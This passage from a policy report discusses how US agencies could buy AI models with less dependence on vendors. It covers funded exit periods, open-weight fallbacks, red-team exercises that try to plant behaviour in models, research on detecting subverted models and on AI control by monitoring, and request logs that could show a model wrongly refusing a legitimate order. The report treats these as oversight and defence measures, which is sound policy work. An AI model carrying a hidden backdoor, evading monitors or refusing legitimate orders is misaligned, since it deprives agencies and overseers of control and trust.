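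A funded exit period is cheaper. The vendor agrees to keep the service running for, say, 180 days after either side gives notice, and the agency sets aside money to pay for it. With this clause, the Department would not have had to rely on Amodei's offer of help or the president's threats. The clause can't help if the vendor goes bankrupt or a court orders it to stop, so the most important systems still need a substitute.

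GSA's drafts would make it easier for agencies to change vendors by requiring contractors to let them export their data, including past conversations and uploaded documents, in standard formats. The agency would keep its records, but another model might still respond differently to the same instructions. The drafts would also make a contractor pay the cost of removing its system, but only if the government ended the contract over the rules on bias. In the June version, the contractor would first get written notice and a chance to fix the problem. Neither draft would make a contractor pay this cost if it withdrew on its own.

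### Open models as a fallback

A model with published weights is a suitable backup because no vendor can withdraw the copy an agency already has, but the agency gives up some performance. CAISI found, for example, that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. That gap may hardly matter for summarising routine reports, but it could be decisive in defending a network against an attacker who has the newest model.

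American agencies are not allowed to use DeepSeek's models, so they would have to rely on open models from permitted developers. This result is only a rough guide to those models.

Agencies that use open models also have nobody to hold to the contract. The contractors' association PSC (2026) told GSA that the June draft's duties were unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A company that publishes a file for anyone to download may not know that an agency is using it, so it can't give the agency 30 days' notice. Vought's December memorandum exempts models acquired under free open-source licences from its requirements, but tells agencies to do their own checks before using them.

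A government could go further and train its own model, which would give it the training data and a complete record of how the model was made. But it would need the chips and engineers that the leading companies compete for, so a small model for a narrow task, such as sorting maintenance reports, is more realistic than a rival to Claude or ChatGPT.

### Public programmes and independent auditors

Buyers can only demand security measures that exist and that someone can check. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to help develop such measures through four programmes.

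The first step would be exercises in which friendly experts attack AI companies. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' systems. Specialist firms would start with generous access and try to plant behaviour in models on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for developers with federal contracts above a certain value. The precedent is a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to expose serious weaknesses in military networks.

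NIST would also write voluntary security standards at three levels. The lowest would protect against insiders and criminal groups with about ten skilled people and up to $1 million. The highest would protect against states that can assign 1,000 people for several years and spend close to $1 billion. An agency could then require one of these levels in its contract instead of writing its own list of controls.

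The other two proposals are a centre, run through the Department of Homeland Security, where AI developers and security agencies would share information about threats, and new programmes at the government's advanced research agencies. The programmes would study how to detect subverted models, how to secure the computers developers use, and AI control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is compromised. Control methods include giving the model only narrow tasks, isolating it from other systems, and monitoring its written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble.

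Most of these measures would protect an honest vendor from outsiders and from its own staff. A company whose leaders wanted to corrupt a model could do so and still pass a break-in exercise, meet the NIST standard and share threat reports. Research on detection and control would be more useful to a buyer that distrusts the vendor, because the buyer could apply the results without the vendor's help. Even before the research is finished, the buyer could refuse to let any single model both propose and carry out a dangerous action.

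Independent auditors could examine what a vendor won't show its customers. Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box testing insufficient for national security and cite Casper and colleagues, who argue that a rigorous audit needs deeper access. The testing rights in GSA's March draft covered only the system as users receive it. Auditors with security clearances, working at the vendor's offices, could inspect more of the system without giving the agency the trade secrets that the June draft protects.

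The contract should specify who chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that depends on the vendor for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and one that depends on the agency may be too quick to find the fault the agency suspects. Congress could reduce both problems by funding the audits separately and having a third body assign the auditors.

### Misuse by officials

Limiting vendors' control also removes a possible check on the government. Suppose an official wants to identify everyone who attended a protest and find pretexts for arresting them. By hand, this would take many analysts, some of whom might refuse or alert an inspector or a journalist. With a model that never refuses, the official could do it alone. A model trained to refuse such requests could replace a little of the resistance that human staff provide.

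This is a serious objection to some of the terms, but not to most. A fixed version, a ban on remote access, a second supplier and an exit period do not change what the model refuses to do. The check disappears only if the vendor must remove the refusals, or if the agency holds the weights and trains the refusals away. A right to all lawful uses removes the vendor's contractual limits, but officials must still obey the law. A government can therefore protect itself from a shut-off or an unannounced update without acquiring a model that follows every instruction.

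The vendor is also badly placed to act as a check on how officials use the model. It can't see their requests if the model runs on an isolated network, and if the vendor hosts the model itself, a private company can read the government's secrets. The vendor's executives may give in to keep a contract, and if they refuse, the agency can switch to a competitor that will comply. A hidden safeguard would be a backdoor, even if the vendor had good reasons for adding it.

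Courts, legislators and inspectors general have legal authority that vendors lack, but they usually learn of misuse late, if at all. Purchasing terms could help them. The contract could list the few refusals that the agency and the vendor both want, such as refusing to help conceal a crime, and the agency could test them like any other feature. It could also require a log of every request, stored where the officials who use the model can't delete it. GSA's March draft already called for tools to keep detailed records of how a system processes government data. An inspector with access to this log could find the search for protesters, and a commander could use it to show that the model had wrongly refused a legitimate order.
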